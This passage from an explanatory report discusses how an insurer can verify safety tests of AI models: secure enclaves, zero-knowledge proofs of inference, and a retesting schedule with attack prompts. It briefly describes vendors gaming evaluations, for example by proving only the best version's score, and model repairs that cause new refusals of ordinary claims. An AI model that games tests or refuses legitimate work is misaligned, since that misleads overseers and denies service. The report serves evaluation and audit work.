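Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on ordinary processors and reported that it cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip (GPU). That figure leaves out the extra cost of the enclave. Using their own prices, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12, the ratio is about 48. Even at the higher cost, a test with 300 answers of 200 tokens each would cost under $4 and take about nine hours, not counting the time to read the prompts.

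Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which slow models down much less. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) still describes running large models entirely inside enclaves as impractical. That is probably right for models that need many machines, but most hardened open-weight models are smaller.

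In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (November 2026) reported what they believe is the first such test of one organisation's leading proprietary model with another's secret prompts. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU, using unpublished prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, decrypted and graded the answers. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

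AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and verified the attestation, and many of the paper's authors work there. The plan was to restrict any hidden code to approved operations that can't send data out. Rewriting Gemini to fit that rule would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code it couldn't inspect.

Any user of an enclave also has to trust the chip maker, whose keys make the signatures believable. Researchers disagree about whether an enclave is secure against the owner of the building it runs in. Schnabl and colleagues count encrypted memory as protection against physical attacks, whereas *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that enclaves are designed to stop software attacks, not someone with physical access to the machine. The insurer can avoid the question by requiring the enclave to run in a data centre the vendor doesn't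 control.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a vendor prove that a model with a certain hash gave a certain answer, without revealing the weights. It relies on mathematics rather than trust in a chip. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) convert the model into a long list of equations and publish a hash of its weights. They run the test as usual, then generate a proof for each answer showing that the equations hold, and combine the proofs and the score into a bundle that anyone can check.

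Later, a customer can pick an answer it received and demand proof that the same model produced it. Proving a random sample of answers takes much less work than proving all of them. If a host secretly uses another model for 5% of requests, a random sample of 60 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one from the other model.

In 2024, the method took 46 minutes to produce a proof for each token from a toy language model with 250,000 parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it tested on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 processes about 110 tokens a second, and that a proof for a 1,024-token request takes 17 seconds to check. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's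 *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve still uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model without it.

FlashProve's speed is less impressive than it sounds, because by default each proof checks only one token, the most likely one after a 1,024-token passage. This description comes from Solberg (2026), whose paper *Sable* presents a rival system, though he also lists FlashProve's advantages. Sable checks every token of a reply, including random choices and the decision to stop. Proving 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6 cents. At that rate, proofs for 300 attack prompts would cost about $19. But Sable's proofs gradually leak the model's weights, so it suits only open-weight models.

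Both systems prove that an output came from a version of the model modified to calculate with whole numbers. Sable's version has the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3% of the time, so the insurer should run its safety test on the modified version and put that same version into service. Proof software can also contain mistakes, and Anthropic doesn't promise that FlashProve's paper, formal proofs and running code all match.

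South and colleagues warn that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A vendor could attach a valid proof to a test made of weak attacks, or prove only the score of its best version. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the top scorer.

### When to test again

Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those stop being true. They recommend a mix of periodic audits, reviews after major changes, and continuous automated checks. For the insurer, that could mean a monthly comparison of hashes or answers, a full test every year, and the following checks after a change:

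| Change | Check before further use |
|---|---|
| same files and settings on another server | compare hashes and answers |
| new server software | compare answers; short test if they differ |
| compression of the tested model | short test |
| edited standing instructions or guardrail settings | short test |
| new weights or any further fine-tuning | full test |
| guardrail removed or replaced | full test |
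| new tool that can send money or customer data | full test |
| newly published kind of attack | short test with that attack; full test if it works |

A full test includes adaptive attacks and the insurer's own tools. A short one might use 300 new attack prompts of the same kinds as before and 300 ordinary claims. The insurer should decide in advance what result will lead to a full test, such as 20 or more successful attacks. A model that still fails on 4% of attack prompts would have about a 2% chance of reaching 20. If the failure rate had doubled to 8%, the chance would be about 83%, so passing the short test doesn't rule out a moderate decline.

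The tester should also confirm repairs, since a vendor's word is no better than OpenAI's unverified statement that it had fixed its monitoring. Repeating the attack once isn't enough. If nothing has changed, an attack that used to work 30% of the time has only a 3% chance of failing ten times in a row. An attack that worked 5% of the time would have to fail 59 times in a row to give similar confidence. The tester should then try reworded versions, in case the vendor trained the model to refuse one exact sentence, and rerun the ordinary claims, because the repair may have caused new refusals.

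The certificate itself can state when it lapses:

> This result covers the model files with the listed hashes, version 14 of the standing instructions, version 3 of the guardrail and the six listed tools. It lapses after 12 months, or earlier if any of them changes without the agreed check. The tester may withdraw it if a new attack succeeds.

If a vendor hosts the model, the contract should require the vendor to give notice of every change and to keep the old version available until the insurer has finished checking the new one. Otherwise the insurer may have to choose between an untested model and no model.
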